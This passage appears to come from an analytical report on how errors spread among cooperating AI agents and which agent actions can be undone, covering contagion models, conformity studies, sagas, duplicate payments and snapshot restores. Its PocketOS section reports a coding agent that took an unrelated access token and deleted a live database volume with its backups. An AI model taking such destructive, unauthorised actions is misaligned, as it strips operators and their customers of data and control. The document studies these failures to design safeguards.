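Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, derives this formula for independent errors and a constant catching rate. With five workers and p = 0.05, it gives:

| Share of errors the hub catches | Jobs that fail | F |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.6% | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 11.9% | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | 4.9% | 0.98 |

The hub must catch about four fifths of the errors just to match the error rate of one agent. For small p, the break-even share is roughly 1 − 1/n, so with ten workers the hub must catch about nine errors in ten.

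The comparison is unfair to the team, however, because the single agent in the denominator has only one chance to go wrong. An agent that did all five parts itself, with the same error rate and no checker, would also fail 22.6% of the time. The ratio of 4.5 therefore reflects the number of parts and is not evidence against dividing them among five agents.

The formula is more useful for showing how much depends on d, which in turn depends on what the hub can see. In Banu's proof, the hub finds errors by comparing the workers' outputs with one another and with the original task. If all the workers use the same wrong number, their outputs do not conflict, and d for that error may be close to zero even if the hub catches most other mistakes.

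### A model of contagion

The hub formula doesn't cover errors that workers pass to each other. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models this by following one false claim through a network of agents. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states or depends on it, but not if it quotes the claim in order to reject it.

Let sⱼ(t) be the probability that agent j holds the claim in round t. Let Lᵢⱼ be 1 if agent i reads agent j's output, and 0 if it does not. The transmission rate β is the chance that an agent holding the claim passes it to one particular reader in one round. Agent j therefore passes the claim to agent i with probability βLᵢⱼsⱼ(t), and fails to do so with probability 1 − βLᵢⱼsⱼ(t). If the attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail is the product of these terms. At least one succeeds with probability

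fᵢ(t) = 1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βLᵢⱼsⱼ(t)).

Only an agent that does not yet hold the claim can newly adopt it, which brings in a factor of 1 − sᵢ(t). An agent that does hold it drops it with probability δ per round, because it notices the mistake, checks a source or loses the passage from its context. Adding the two groups gives

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))fᵢ(t).

While the claim is still rare, 1 − sᵢ(t) is close to 1, and fᵢ(t) is close to the sum of the separate chances. The equation simplifies to

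sᵢ(t+1) ≈ (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + β∑ⱼLᵢⱼsⱼ(t).

The network now affects only the last sum, and the spectral radius ρ(L) summarises its effect in a single number. If every agent holds a number and, in each round, replaces it with the sum of the numbers held by the agents it reads, then over many rounds the total grows by some average factor per round. That factor is the spectral radius (formally, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of the table L). If five agents all read each other, each number becomes the sum of four others, so the spectral radius is 4. With a hub and four workers, the workers each copy the hub's number in one round, and the hub adds up the four copies in the next. The number grows fourfold in two rounds, an average of twofold per round, so the spectral radius is 2.

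The claim therefore grows by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ(L) per round, and it spreads from a small start when

βρ(L) > δ.

In the example of a hub with four workers, if β = 0.3 and δ = 0.5, growth is 1 − 0.5 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.1, so the expected number of agents holding the claim rises by about 10% per round. Suppose a check halves what the hub passes on, to 0.15, and the workers are unchanged. Passing the claim from the hub to the workers and back takes two rounds and contributes a factor of 4 × 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.18, or √0.18 ≈ 0.42 per round. Growth falls to 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.92, and the claim dies out. The same check on one worker instead of the hub would lower growth only to 1.06, so the claim would keep spreading.

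How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. With the original rates, an average of 1.7 agents hold an error after one round if it started at the hub, and 0.8 if it started at a worker. Xie and colleagues found a much larger gap in two real frameworks with a hub, CrewAI and LangGraph. A false claim that started at the hub reached every agent in both, but when it started at a worker, the average infection rate was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph, because the claim could only spread if the hub adopted it.

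### What the growth condition misses in a chain

In a one-way chain, each agent reads only the agent before it. The numbers in the thought experiment all become zero after a few rounds, so the spectral radius is zero. The condition for growth becomes 0 > δ, which can never hold. Yet when Xie and colleagues tested a chain of five agents, the item they were tracking reached 92% of the agents.

The growth condition describes errors that keep multiplying over many rounds, which requires a loop, such as a group chat or an orchestrator that keeps exchanging messages with its workers. A chain has no loop, but an error can still pass through it once, from the first agent to the last. At the rates that Xie and colleagues estimated for their chain (β = 0.92 and δ = 0.005), the expected number of agents holding the error rises from 1 to 1.9 in the first round, even though the long-run growth factor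 is below 1. A system that does not meet the condition is therefore safe from runaway spread, but an error can still reach the agent that sends the payment.

The supervisor of a chain of agents needs to know how likely an error is to survive each handoff. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) estimates this for pipelines such as researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer, in which each agent sees only its predecessor's text. It models the spread of a fabricated claim as a Markov process, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The estimated probability that the fabrication escapes detection rises from 24.6% at the first handoff to 89.3% at the last. The final reviewer, on which many such designs rely, is therefore in the worst position to catch it.

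A plausible reason errors spread is that evidence gets lost when one agent hands work to another. Banu applies a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality, to these handoffs. It implies that a message can't contain more information about a result than the sender had, and may contain less. For example, the reviewer has only a polished paragraph about the source that the researcher had.

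An agent may adopt another agent's error even when it has the evidence itself. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) kept the downstream agent's evidence fixed and varied only the upstream agent's message, across five sets of questions and five receiving models. A wrong message overrode up to 32% of the answers the receiver otherwise got right. In 94% of the cases examined, the receiver switched to the sender's specific wrong answer, so it was copying the error rather than just getting confused. Detecting and removing the wrong messages recovered part of the loss.

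### How well the contagion model fits

Xie and colleagues fitted β and δ for four topologies, each with five agents, five rounds and 20 trials. Coverage is the share of agents that had adopted the tracked item by the end.

| Topology | Spectral radius | β | δ | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub with four workers | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92.0% |
| Chain with occasional links back | 1 or more, if any link back exists | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82.3% |
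| All to all | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98.2% |

The fitted curves lie close to the observed ones, with mean squared errors between 0.0008 and 0.0045. These low errors are weaker evidence for the model than they appear, because each fit adjusts two numbers to match four averaged points. Each fit also starts every agent at the same probability, which removes any information about where the item began. The tracked item was a meaningless code, so β here measures copying rather than belief. β is supposed to describe how susceptible the agents are, separately from how they are connected, but it varies from 0.37 to 0.92 between topologies, so it evidently includes some of the network's effect.

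The fit was looser on logs of real tasks containing false claims, with an average squared error of 0.029. In these tests, a false claim usually reached the final product if it looked like a legitimate part of the job. A bare false claim hardly ever did, except in one combination of framework and task, where it did so in 46.7% of runs. Xie and colleagues describe their growth condition as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk, which seems right.

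*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) replaces the single rate β with measured behaviour. It estimates how often each agent rejects, revises or adopts misleading input, then combines these estimates along the route the messages take. This method suits chains better because its prediction does not require a loop, and it allows for an agent that passes on a milder version of the error. However, a firm would have to measure its own agents first.

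### Stopping a claim on its way

As a remedy, Xie and colleagues also built a software layer that sits between the agents and tracks provenance, meaning where each claim came from and what supports it. The layer splits every message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. Claims that follow from the record go through. If a claim contradicts the record, the layer holds the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. They call this step rollback, although it does not restore a snapshot.

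A claim is uncertain if it neither follows from the record nor contradicts it. The operator chooses how to handle such claims. The setting that uses the fewest resources forwards them with a warning and keeps them out of the confirmed record. A middle setting verifies uncertain claims only from influential agents, such as hubs, and the strict setting verifies them all. The table shows averages across three frameworks, with self-review and another filter for comparison.

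| Method | Runs free of the error | Runs free of the error and usable | Tokens per usable run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Provenance layer, cheapest setting | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Provenance layer, middle setting | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Provenance layer, strict setting | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| AGrail, a filter on whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |

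The third column matters because AGrail stopped many errors by stopping the work. The strict setting of the provenance layer cost nearly three times as much as the cheapest one and gained five percentage points. The averages also hide weaker results. On LangGraph, the cheapest setting kept the error out in only 58.3% of runs under one type of false claim.

Xie and colleagues then removed parts of the layer one at a time. When it could detect bad claims but not hold or return them, only 3.1% of runs stayed free of the error, compared with 2.2% with no layer. This version also used almost five times as many tokens as the unprotected system. Blocking without proper detection did little better, at 14.4%. Detection alone is probably no more useful to a person who receives an alert but cannot hold the message, since the other agents will have read it by the time the person responds.

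The layer needs a source to compare claims with. In these experiments, the researchers supplied a knowledge base. In a firm's own system, the record may contain nothing about a claim, and the layer then treats that claim as uncertain.

### Does adding agents multiply errors?

Kim and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of teams with single agents, testing 260 configurations that combined nine models, five architectures and six sets of tasks. All configurations had the same tools, prompts and token budget. The tasks covered web research, finance, planning in Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line work.

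The 80.8% gain mentioned earlier came from financial analysis under an orchestrator, where success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. The agents could study regulation, company filings and operations separately before the orchestrator combined their findings. The 70.0% loss came from independent agents on the Minecraft tasks, where success fell from 56.8% to 17.0%. Those tasks consist of a few steps in strict order, so there was little work to divide among the agents. Across all the results, teams did 0.3% worse on average than single agents.

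Kim and colleagues also report that independent systems amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised systems 4.4 times. The paper defines these figures as a measure of the extra computation that coordination failures cause, estimated from the tokens in the traces, so they are not failure rates. Its task-level measure, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, is about 1.1 to 1.3. The third column below calculates this ratio from the average success rates.

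| Architecture | Success rate | Failures relative to a single agent | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

A single agent already fails 53.4% of the time here, so no team could fail 17 times as often. Banu likewise warns against reading the two numbers as estimates of n or d in the hub formula. The 17.2 is hard to interpret even as a measure of extra work, because independent agents exchange no messages and Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures among them. In their statistical model of performance, trace-level amplification had no significant effect once the other measures were included (p = 0.658).

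Architectures in which an orchestrator or other agents check the work reduced factual errors by 22.7% on average, while independent systems increased them by 4.6%. Centralised teams omitted needed context in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% for independent teams. Hybrid teams had the most coordination failures, at 12.4%, so additional channels between agents can also introduce errors.

The most robust finding was that extra agents brought little or no benefit on tasks where a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The newest models in the main comparison were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and today's models exceed that rate on many more tasks. In a smaller test with three later models, independent agents did 22.2% worse than a single agent with GPT-5.2 but 11.1% better with Gemini 3.0 Pro, so even independent teams don't always do worse than a single agent.

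### Do stronger models correct each other or agree too readily?

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026) argues that capable agents tend to pass on each other's mistakes instead of correcting them. Four agents with different roles, such as risk manager and consumer advocate, judged 5,760 synthetic credit applications one after another, and each saw what the earlier ones had written. Teams built on a small model of 3 billion parameters agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of errors. With models of 70 billion parameters or more, agreement exceeded 99.9% and correction fell below 0.1%.

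The paper's explanation is that a stronger model writes more persuasive reasons, which later agents treat as evidence. With a 70-billion-parameter model, approval rates varied by at least 14 percentage points depending on which role spoke first, and were lowest when the risk manager did. This variation is good evidence that earlier agents influenced later ones. The near-total agreement is weaker evidence, because every role in a team used the same model, and the later agents might have made the same decision on their own.

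In experiments on conformity, by contrast, larger models followed wrong peers less often. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models of 4 billion parameters or fewer followed them in 27.8% of cases, and models of 27 billion or more in only 7.1%. Each peer that gave the right answer made the larger models less likely to follow the wrong ones, whereas the smaller models kept following the wrong peers until those peers were nearly outnumbered. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an earlier test in which all eleven models conformed, but the larger ones did so less.

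Model size does not remove the problem, though. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that every frontier model it tested conformed to some degree. The models conformed readily when the wrong answer was close to their own, but hardly at all when it was far off. Ten peers were not reliably more persuasive than five, so it seems that a few agents can be enough to spread a plausible mistake.

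An agent should sometimes give way to its peers, so making models more stubborn is not an obvious solution. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, found across four open-weight models and seven sets of questions that agreement among peers misled a correct model much more easily than it corrected a wrong one. Asking models to reason or reflect did not reliably help. A study of 23 models, which the paper on herding also cites, found that measures to help models resist wrong peers generally made them less receptive to right ones. Reasoning improved both resistance and receptiveness on problems a model could work out for itself, but the trade-off remained on hard science and factual recall.

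Models can also share an error without seeing each other's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. On one large collection, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, well above chance, and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one of the 15 had the right answer.

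Averaging models' answers has the same weakness. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates and found that two models' errors on the same items had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. Averaging 15 models would have cut their bias by a factor of 3.87 if their errors had been independent, but on one set of questions it did not reduce the bias at all.

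The two sides of the dispute are therefore partly measuring different things. A larger model seems harder to talk out of a correct answer when the question has a definite solution. That resistance may not help in a chain of judgements about credit, where the first agent supplies the reasoning as well as the verdict. Strong models with the same blind spot can also make the same error without influencing one another. The evidence for shared errors is more troubling for an overseer, because keeping the agents apart until they have answered does not remove those errors.

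### The wrong price and its supporters

In the billing job, the migration agent adopts the mapping agent's error when it writes the wrong price into 400 customer records. If it then checks those records against the price table, they match. The notice agent adopts the error by quoting 240 dollars a month in the emails, and the billing agent adopts it by charging that amount. Both agents rely on the price by acting on it, even if they never state that it is correct. The orchestrator adopts the error last, when it reads three consistent reports and accepts the work.

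The error spreads through a table that several agents read, so no agent has to persuade another. Each agent is instructed to use the table, so β is close to 1. Influence runs one way, from the table to its readers, and the growth condition gives no warning in that case. A loop appears if the migration agent reports that it has verified the prices and the orchestrator adds this to the shared plan. The other agents then read a confirmation that came from the table itself. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general danger that a system stores an early error as an assumption and the error later reappears as apparent corroboration.

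Once the claim has settled among most of the agents and stays there, the system has reached what Xie and colleagues call false consensus. The agreement looks like evidence, since four agents and 400 records all give the same price. But evidence should be more likely if the price is right than if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the price is wrong, after seeing agreement = odds before × P(agreement | wrong) / P(agreement | right).

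Agents that copy an entry from the table will agree whether or not the entry is right. The probability that they agree is 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and their agreement does not change the odds that the entry is right. A fifth agent that read the same table would not change the odds either.

Agreement would be evidence if the agents had read the old contracts separately. If two agents each independently misread 5% of contracts, both would be wrong in only one case in 400. But two copies of the same model are unlikely to err independently on the same awkward clause, as the shared errors on Colombian law suggest. A better check is to compare the new table with a different kind of record, such as an invoice. Last year's invoice for one of these customers shows $240 for the whole year, while the table implies $2,880.

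## Which actions can be undone

Suppose someone at the firm compares last year's invoice with the price table only after the agents have finished. They can correct the entry in a few seconds, but 400 customers have already read and paid the wrong price, and the old records are gone. How much the firm can still put right depends on what kinds of action the agents took and what the firm saved beforehand.

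### Rewinding an agent and rewinding the world

The operator can always rewind an agent's own state, because the operator stores it as data. Rewinding wastes only the time and computation already used.

World state is harder to rewind because other people and systems hold parts of it, such as the copy of an email in a customer's inbox. Zhai and colleagues argue that more capable agents will not change this, and that the only things that can help are changes to the tools, such as adding a cancel function to a service, or to the order of the work, such as leaving irreversible steps until later.

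Rewinding only the agent can make things worse, because the agent forgets what it did while the effects remain. Models can lose track of past events even without a rewind. In *SagaLLM*, Chang and Geng (2025) had several models plan travel to a wedding, then revise the plan after a traffic alert at 1:00 p.m. DeepSeek R1, now an old model, produced a new schedule in which a driver left for the airport just after 1:00, although under the original schedule the driver had been there since 12:40.

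### Four classes of action

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes according to their effect on world state:

- No change: the action only reads, as when an agent queries a database.
- Exactly reversible: another action restores the earlier state completely, as when an agent sets a flag and then clears it.
- Compensable: nothing restores the earlier state, but a further action leads to an acceptable one. Cancelling a ticket for a fee is an example.
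- Irreversible: no action can restore the earlier state or adequately compensate for the change, as when an agent deletes the only copy of some data.

In symbols, let W be the world state and a(W) the state after action a. The action is exactly reversible if some action a⁻¹ gives

a⁻¹(a(W)) = W.

An action is compensable if the best available follow-up action leads to a state that differs from the original one but that the people responsible can accept. The border between compensable and irreversible actions therefore depends partly on human judgement.

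Researchers disagree about whether a sent email can be undone. Zhai and colleagues count it as compensable because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi's *Can You Undo It?* (2026) treats any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, because the readers still know what they read. Both rules seem to give too little weight to the email's content. A correction repairs most of the harm from a wrong price, but almost none of the harm from disclosing another customer's bank details.

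Waghmare and Sufi add a class for actions that are hard to recover from, where recovery requires another person, an outside process or an open-ended effort.

A series of actions is only as reversible as its least reversible step. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, express this by giving each undo step u a score φ(u) between 0 and 1, and scoring a whole undo sequence π by its minimum:

φ(π) = min φ(u), over all steps u in π.

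If undoing an action takes ten steps and one of them is impossible, the action scores 0, even if the other nine are perfect. Automatically blocking low-scoring actions improved average performance in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and task domain, so the score works better as a warning than as a general rule for refusing actions.

### What exact restoration requires

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration:

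- Someone or something has recorded the earlier state in full before the change.
- The agent, or whoever it acts for, already has the authority to write that state back without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An agent may lack permission to restore old values even when a complete audit log contains all of them. In the billing job, the price table meets all three requirements while the mapping agent is working on it, if the firm keeps old versions. Once the notice agent has emailed the prices to customers, restoring the table no longer reverses all the effects of the change.

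A tool's name therefore does not determine an action's class. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into a web page, closed the tab without saving and reopened it with the browser's restore function. Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain text box but Safari did not, and all three lost text in a rich text editor.

A firm can sometimes move an action into a more reversible class by saving its own copy of the earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi's rules require the system to confirm the copy before the action runs. If the save fails, the action returns to its original class.

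### How many tools qualify

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services.

| Class | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 333 | 62.1% |
| Exactly reversible | 31 | 5.8% |
| Compensable | 18 | 3.4% |
| Hard to recover | 39 | 7.3% |
| Irreversible | 115 | 21.5% |

Of the 203 tools that change something, 57% are irreversible and only 15% are exactly reversible. These are shares of tools, and an agent uses some tools more often than others. Zhai and colleagues overlook this. They define a reversibility ratio ρ as the share of available tools that change nothing or are exactly reversible, and infer that in a run of n actions, on average at least (1 − ρ)n cannot be exactly undone. But an agent with two tools might read 500 contracts and send one email. Its ρ is 0.5, yet only one of its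 501 actions cannot be exactly undone.

The protocol lets developers label their tools, for example as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into the classes used in their own registry and compared the two for the 481 tools where this was possible. The classes differed for 118 tools. The labels implied a less recoverable class than the registry in 85 cases and a more recoverable one in 33. Ten tools labelled read-only were classed as irreversible in the registry. The labels also can't mark a tool as compensable, so all 13 compensable tools in the comparison were classed differently. If a firm required approval for every tool classed as compensable or less recoverable, 20 tools would need approval under the registry but not under their own labels.

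The registry is a draft written with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools, rated 148 and matched the draft on only 75. Sufi rated another 67 as less recoverable than the draft did, and six as more recoverable. Sufi is a co-author and mostly approved batches of ratings that an AI had proposed, so the check was not independent. The sample deliberately overrepresents small classes, and weighting each class by its share of the registry raises the match rate to about 74%.

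However, nearly all of that agreement concerns tools at the two ends of the scale. Sufi's review confirmed only one of the 31 tools that the draft called exactly reversible. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might observe a change and who could perform the recovery, which no one compiling a general registry can know. A firm would do better to check the few tools its agents use, in its own setting, than to rely on either set of labels.

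Wrong labels may do more harm when people can see them. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that marks each action as reversible, compensable or irreversible, alongside other controls. In a study with 37 participants, people reported more control over recovery and more trust than with a chat interface, although both interfaces replayed the same outcomes. The study measured how people felt about recovery, so mistaken labels might well have reassured them too.

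### Sagas: compensation in reverse order

Databases have a strict way to undo a group of changes. A transaction takes effect as a whole or not at all, and other users do not see its unfinished changes. This is impractical for a job that lasts hours and involves several companies, because everyone else would have to wait. In *Sagas* (1987), the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such a job into a series of small transactions, each with its own compensation. It works as follows:

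1. The designer pairs every step Tᵢ with a compensating action Cᵢ.
2. The system runs the steps in order. Each takes effect immediately, and the system records it.
3. If every step succeeds, the job is finished and no compensation runs.
4. If a step fails, the system compensates for the completed steps, starting with the latest.

If step j fails, the full sequence is

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁.

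Chang and Geng's example is a trip with five bookings: a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel in Cologne and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the outward flight. It works backwards because later steps depend on earlier ones. The traveller may still have to pay cancellation fees, so the end state is acceptable but not the same as the starting state.

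A step that cannot be undone has no compensating action, so it should come as late as possible. Suppose that m steps remain after it and each fails independently with probability q. The chance that a later failure leaves the job stuck halfway is

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ.

If each step independently has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one step fails after the irreversible step is 18.5% if four steps remain, 5% if one remains and zero if the irreversible step is last. Any steps that must follow it should be steps the system can safely repeat until they succeed.

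Sagas don't automatically undo errors like the one in the billing job, because compensation starts when a step fails, and every step in that job succeeds. The price table loads, the emails go out and the card payments clear. Compensation can also fail. For instance, a customer may have closed the card that should receive a refund, and then a person has to find another way to pay it.

### Sagas for agents

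Chang and Geng's system, SagaLLM, adapts the pattern to teams of agents. It keeps three kinds of record outside the agents' own contexts: the data the job works on, a log of operations with their compensations, and a graph of dependencies. Each link in the graph has the form

(oᵢ, oⱼ, cᵢⱼ),

which means that operation oⱼ depends on operation oᵢ under condition cᵢⱼ. When something fails, the system follows these links to find the later operations that need compensation, so it can leave unrelated ones alone. It then replans only the affected part.

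SagaLLM also uses separate agents to validate results, and a serious validation failure triggers compensation even if no tool has reported an error. In principle, this addresses the weakness of ordinary sagas, as long as the validating agent in the billing job has evidence other than the price table.

The evidence for SagaLLM is thin. Chang and Geng tested it on planning exercises, including a family dinner and the wedding, and report that it handled the traffic alert correctly. They give worked examples instead of success rates, and the tests did not involve cancelling a real booking.

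*STRATUS* (Kang et al.) describes a team of agents that repair faults in cloud computing systems, with separate agents for detecting, diagnosing and fixing them. The system treats each attempted repair as a small transaction and saves a snapshot of it. An undo agent keeps a stack of actions and reverses the most recent one first, as in a saga. The system uses a single severity score to decide whether to keep or undo the repair. The agents can therefore try a risky repair, undo it and try another. On benchmark suites, *STRATUS* outperformed earlier repair agents by a factor of at least 1.5.

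Cloud repair is well suited to undo because the operator controls most of the affected machines and can measure whether a service works. The operator could measure little with the same method in the billing job, because a service can run normally while charging the wrong price.

### When other agents have built on the change

Each step of a saga takes effect immediately, so other agents can use its result before anyone knows whether the whole job will succeed. Chang and Geng accept this to avoid making agents wait for each other. But an agent may then build on a change that another agent later undoes. If the mapping agent corrects the price table, the migration agent's 400 customer records still contain the old price, and somebody has to find those records.

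Restoring a snapshot of the whole system would remove the error, but also any correct work the agents had done since the snapshot. Waghmare and Sufi tested this problem on small text files. An agent edited a file, someone else sometimes made a later change, and the system then tried to undo the agent's edit in one of three ways. Each result in the table was the same for all four versions of the file.

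| Later change by someone else | Restore the saved file | Undo only if nothing else has changed | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In another paragraph | Later work lost | No undo, later work kept | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| On the same line | Later work lost | No undo, later work kept | No undo, later work kept |

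Restoring the saved file always brought back the original text, so a test that checked only for that text would have scored it as a complete success. Merging did best, but it too needed a person to resolve the problem when both changes were on the same line.

Other tools had the same problem. In Git, which tracks versions of code, the usual command for undoing the latest saved change removed a colleague's later change from the project's history and left the agent's in place. In a database, an agent created a table, somebody else added a row, and deleting the table to undo the agent's work also deleted the row. The database then looked exactly as it had at the start. Adding a check for later changes prevented both losses but left the agent's change in place.

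These were staged tests with made-up files and a few repetitions, and the later change was always complete before the undo began. Agents working in parallel could make changes during the undo, which is harder to handle. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a related complaint from a user of the coding tool Cursor that undoing one agent's work also reverted the work of unrelated agents.

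### Payments made twice

Going back can also lead an agent to repeat an action. In an example from *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from faults in outside systems, a payment service charges a card but its reply gets lost. The agent receives only a timeout, so it cannot tell whether the customer has paid. If it tries again, it may charge the customer twice.

Programmers usually prevent duplicate charges with an idempotency key, a unique reference that the caller attaches to a payment request. The service stores the key with the result, and if another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result without charging the card again. This makes the payment idempotent, which means that sending the request twice has the same effect as sending it once.

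This works only if the second request carries the same key as the first. A conventional program creates the key once and saves it. An agent restored to a snapshot from before the payment has lost both the key and its memory of paying, so it may create a new key. In Zheng and colleagues' example, an agent transfers 500 dollars and then crashes while confirming the receipt. The surrounding software restores the agent to a point before the transfer, and the agent sends the money again with a new reference. The bank treats this as a new payment, and the recipient gets 1,000 dollars. Removing the deliberate randomness from the model's output does not reliably prevent this, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the output.

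Zheng and colleagues tested this with one model and a simulated bank. All ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate payment, compared with none of the ten without one. They placed the snapshot just before the payment, so the test shows that the failure can happen but doesn't measure how often it happens in ordinary use. They also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of repeated or leftover effects in all of them, including duplicate emails and customer charges. None of the frameworks guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

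Restoring an agent from a snapshot can also bring back a used approval. If the snapshot includes a manager's single-use approval, the restored agent has it again and no memory of using it. A service that checks only whether the approval is genuine will accept it again, so one approval may permit two actions unless the service itself records its use. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every reuse.

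The general remedy is to record completed actions somewhere that a restore does not touch. Zheng and colleagues propose a layer that compares each new request with this record. If the request has the same purpose as an earlier one, the layer returns the earlier result. If the recipient or another important detail has changed, the layer blocks the request until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work. Zheng and colleagues had not yet built or tested the layer. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes another system, Crab, which gives a restored agent saved responses so that it does not repeat completed actions.

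A simpler precaution for the billing job is to have ordinary software, rather than the agent, generate the key from the customer number and the billing period. A restored billing agent would then send the same key for the same charge.

### A neglected subject

There has been little research on recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. Only 27 offered any way to roll back decisions affected by stored information, while 269 dealt with retrieving that information. None reported how often recovery from corruption succeeded or what resources it required.

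The survey covers only the work one team found, so it cannot show how common rollback is in commercial products. In many search rounds, the team looked specifically for work on rollback and related subjects, so the sample probably overstates how much of the literature covers them.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental businesses manage reservations and payments. The incident is useful here because both the founder and the company that hosted the data described what they had expected to be able to recover. It involved only one agent, so it is not an example of failed coordination.

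The agent was working in a staging (test) environment. According to the founder (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), it had a problem with a login credential and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and deleted the volume in nine seconds with a single command to Railway, the hosting company. The volume had the same name in the test and live environments, according to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), which draws on an interview with the founder.

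PocketOS had backups, but Railway stored them in the volume that the agent deleted. The most recent usable backup was three months old. PocketOS restored it, and the next morning rental businesses had no record of reservations for customers who arrived to collect cars. The restore returned the database to its January state but left other systems as they were in April, so the payment service Stripe continued to bill newer PocketOS clients who had no account in the restored database.

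Railway's account explains part of the confusion. Someone who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo it. Abdelwahab acknowledges in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the same deletion through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect immediately and could not be undone. Railway also kept off-site copies for disasters and eventually recovered the data, although Tom's Hardware reported that Railway's first messages had suggested recovery was impossible. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

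Both accounts come from interested parties, who disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with narrower permissions but agree that the command ran without confirmation or any way to cancel it.

The earlier state therefore still existed, but PocketOS had no authority to restore it and for more than a day did not know whether anyone could. In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, the deletion was hard to recover from, although it looked irreversible at the time. The recovery also could not undo the disruption to the rental businesses on Saturday morning.

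The rescue did not set a precedent that other customers could rely on. In a thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted tables inside a database asked for the same help. The customer was told that this case was very different, because the safeguard covered the deletion of whole volumes.

### The billing job, step by step

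The same questions give a class for each step of the billing job.

| Step | Class | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Read the old contracts | No change | The contents stay within the firm |
| Write the price table | Exactly reversible | The firm keeps old versions, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the prices |
| Copy the records to a test copy | Exactly reversible | The firm can delete the copy, and no outsider has seen it |
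| Switch the firm to the new service | Exactly reversible at first, then compensable | The old system still runs; new sign-ups and payments soon have to be carried back by hand |
| Email the customers | Irreversible as a disclosure | A correction can compensate for most of the harm from a wrong price |
| Charge the cards | Compensable | The firm can issue refunds itself |
| Delete the old records | Irreversible | A separate backup that the firm has tested would make it reversible |

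Zhai and colleagues list settled payments as irreversible, but here the firm received the money and can return it without asking anyone. If an agent had paid a supplier by mistake, the firm would need the supplier's cooperation to get the money back.

The wrong price affects 400 records, 400 emails and 400 sets of charges. The other 1,600 customers have the right prices, so switching everyone back to the old system would undo good work. Undoing the steps in strict reverse order would also be risky, because the firm would refund the charges first and correct the price table last, and the billing agent might charge the wrong price again in between. The firm should therefore pause billing before it starts compensating.

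The rule to leave the least reversible step until late also has an exception. The firm cannot take back the emails, but it should still send them before it charges anyone, because the customers know what they used to pay. If it then waits a few days before charging them, their complaints may reveal the error before there is anything to refund.

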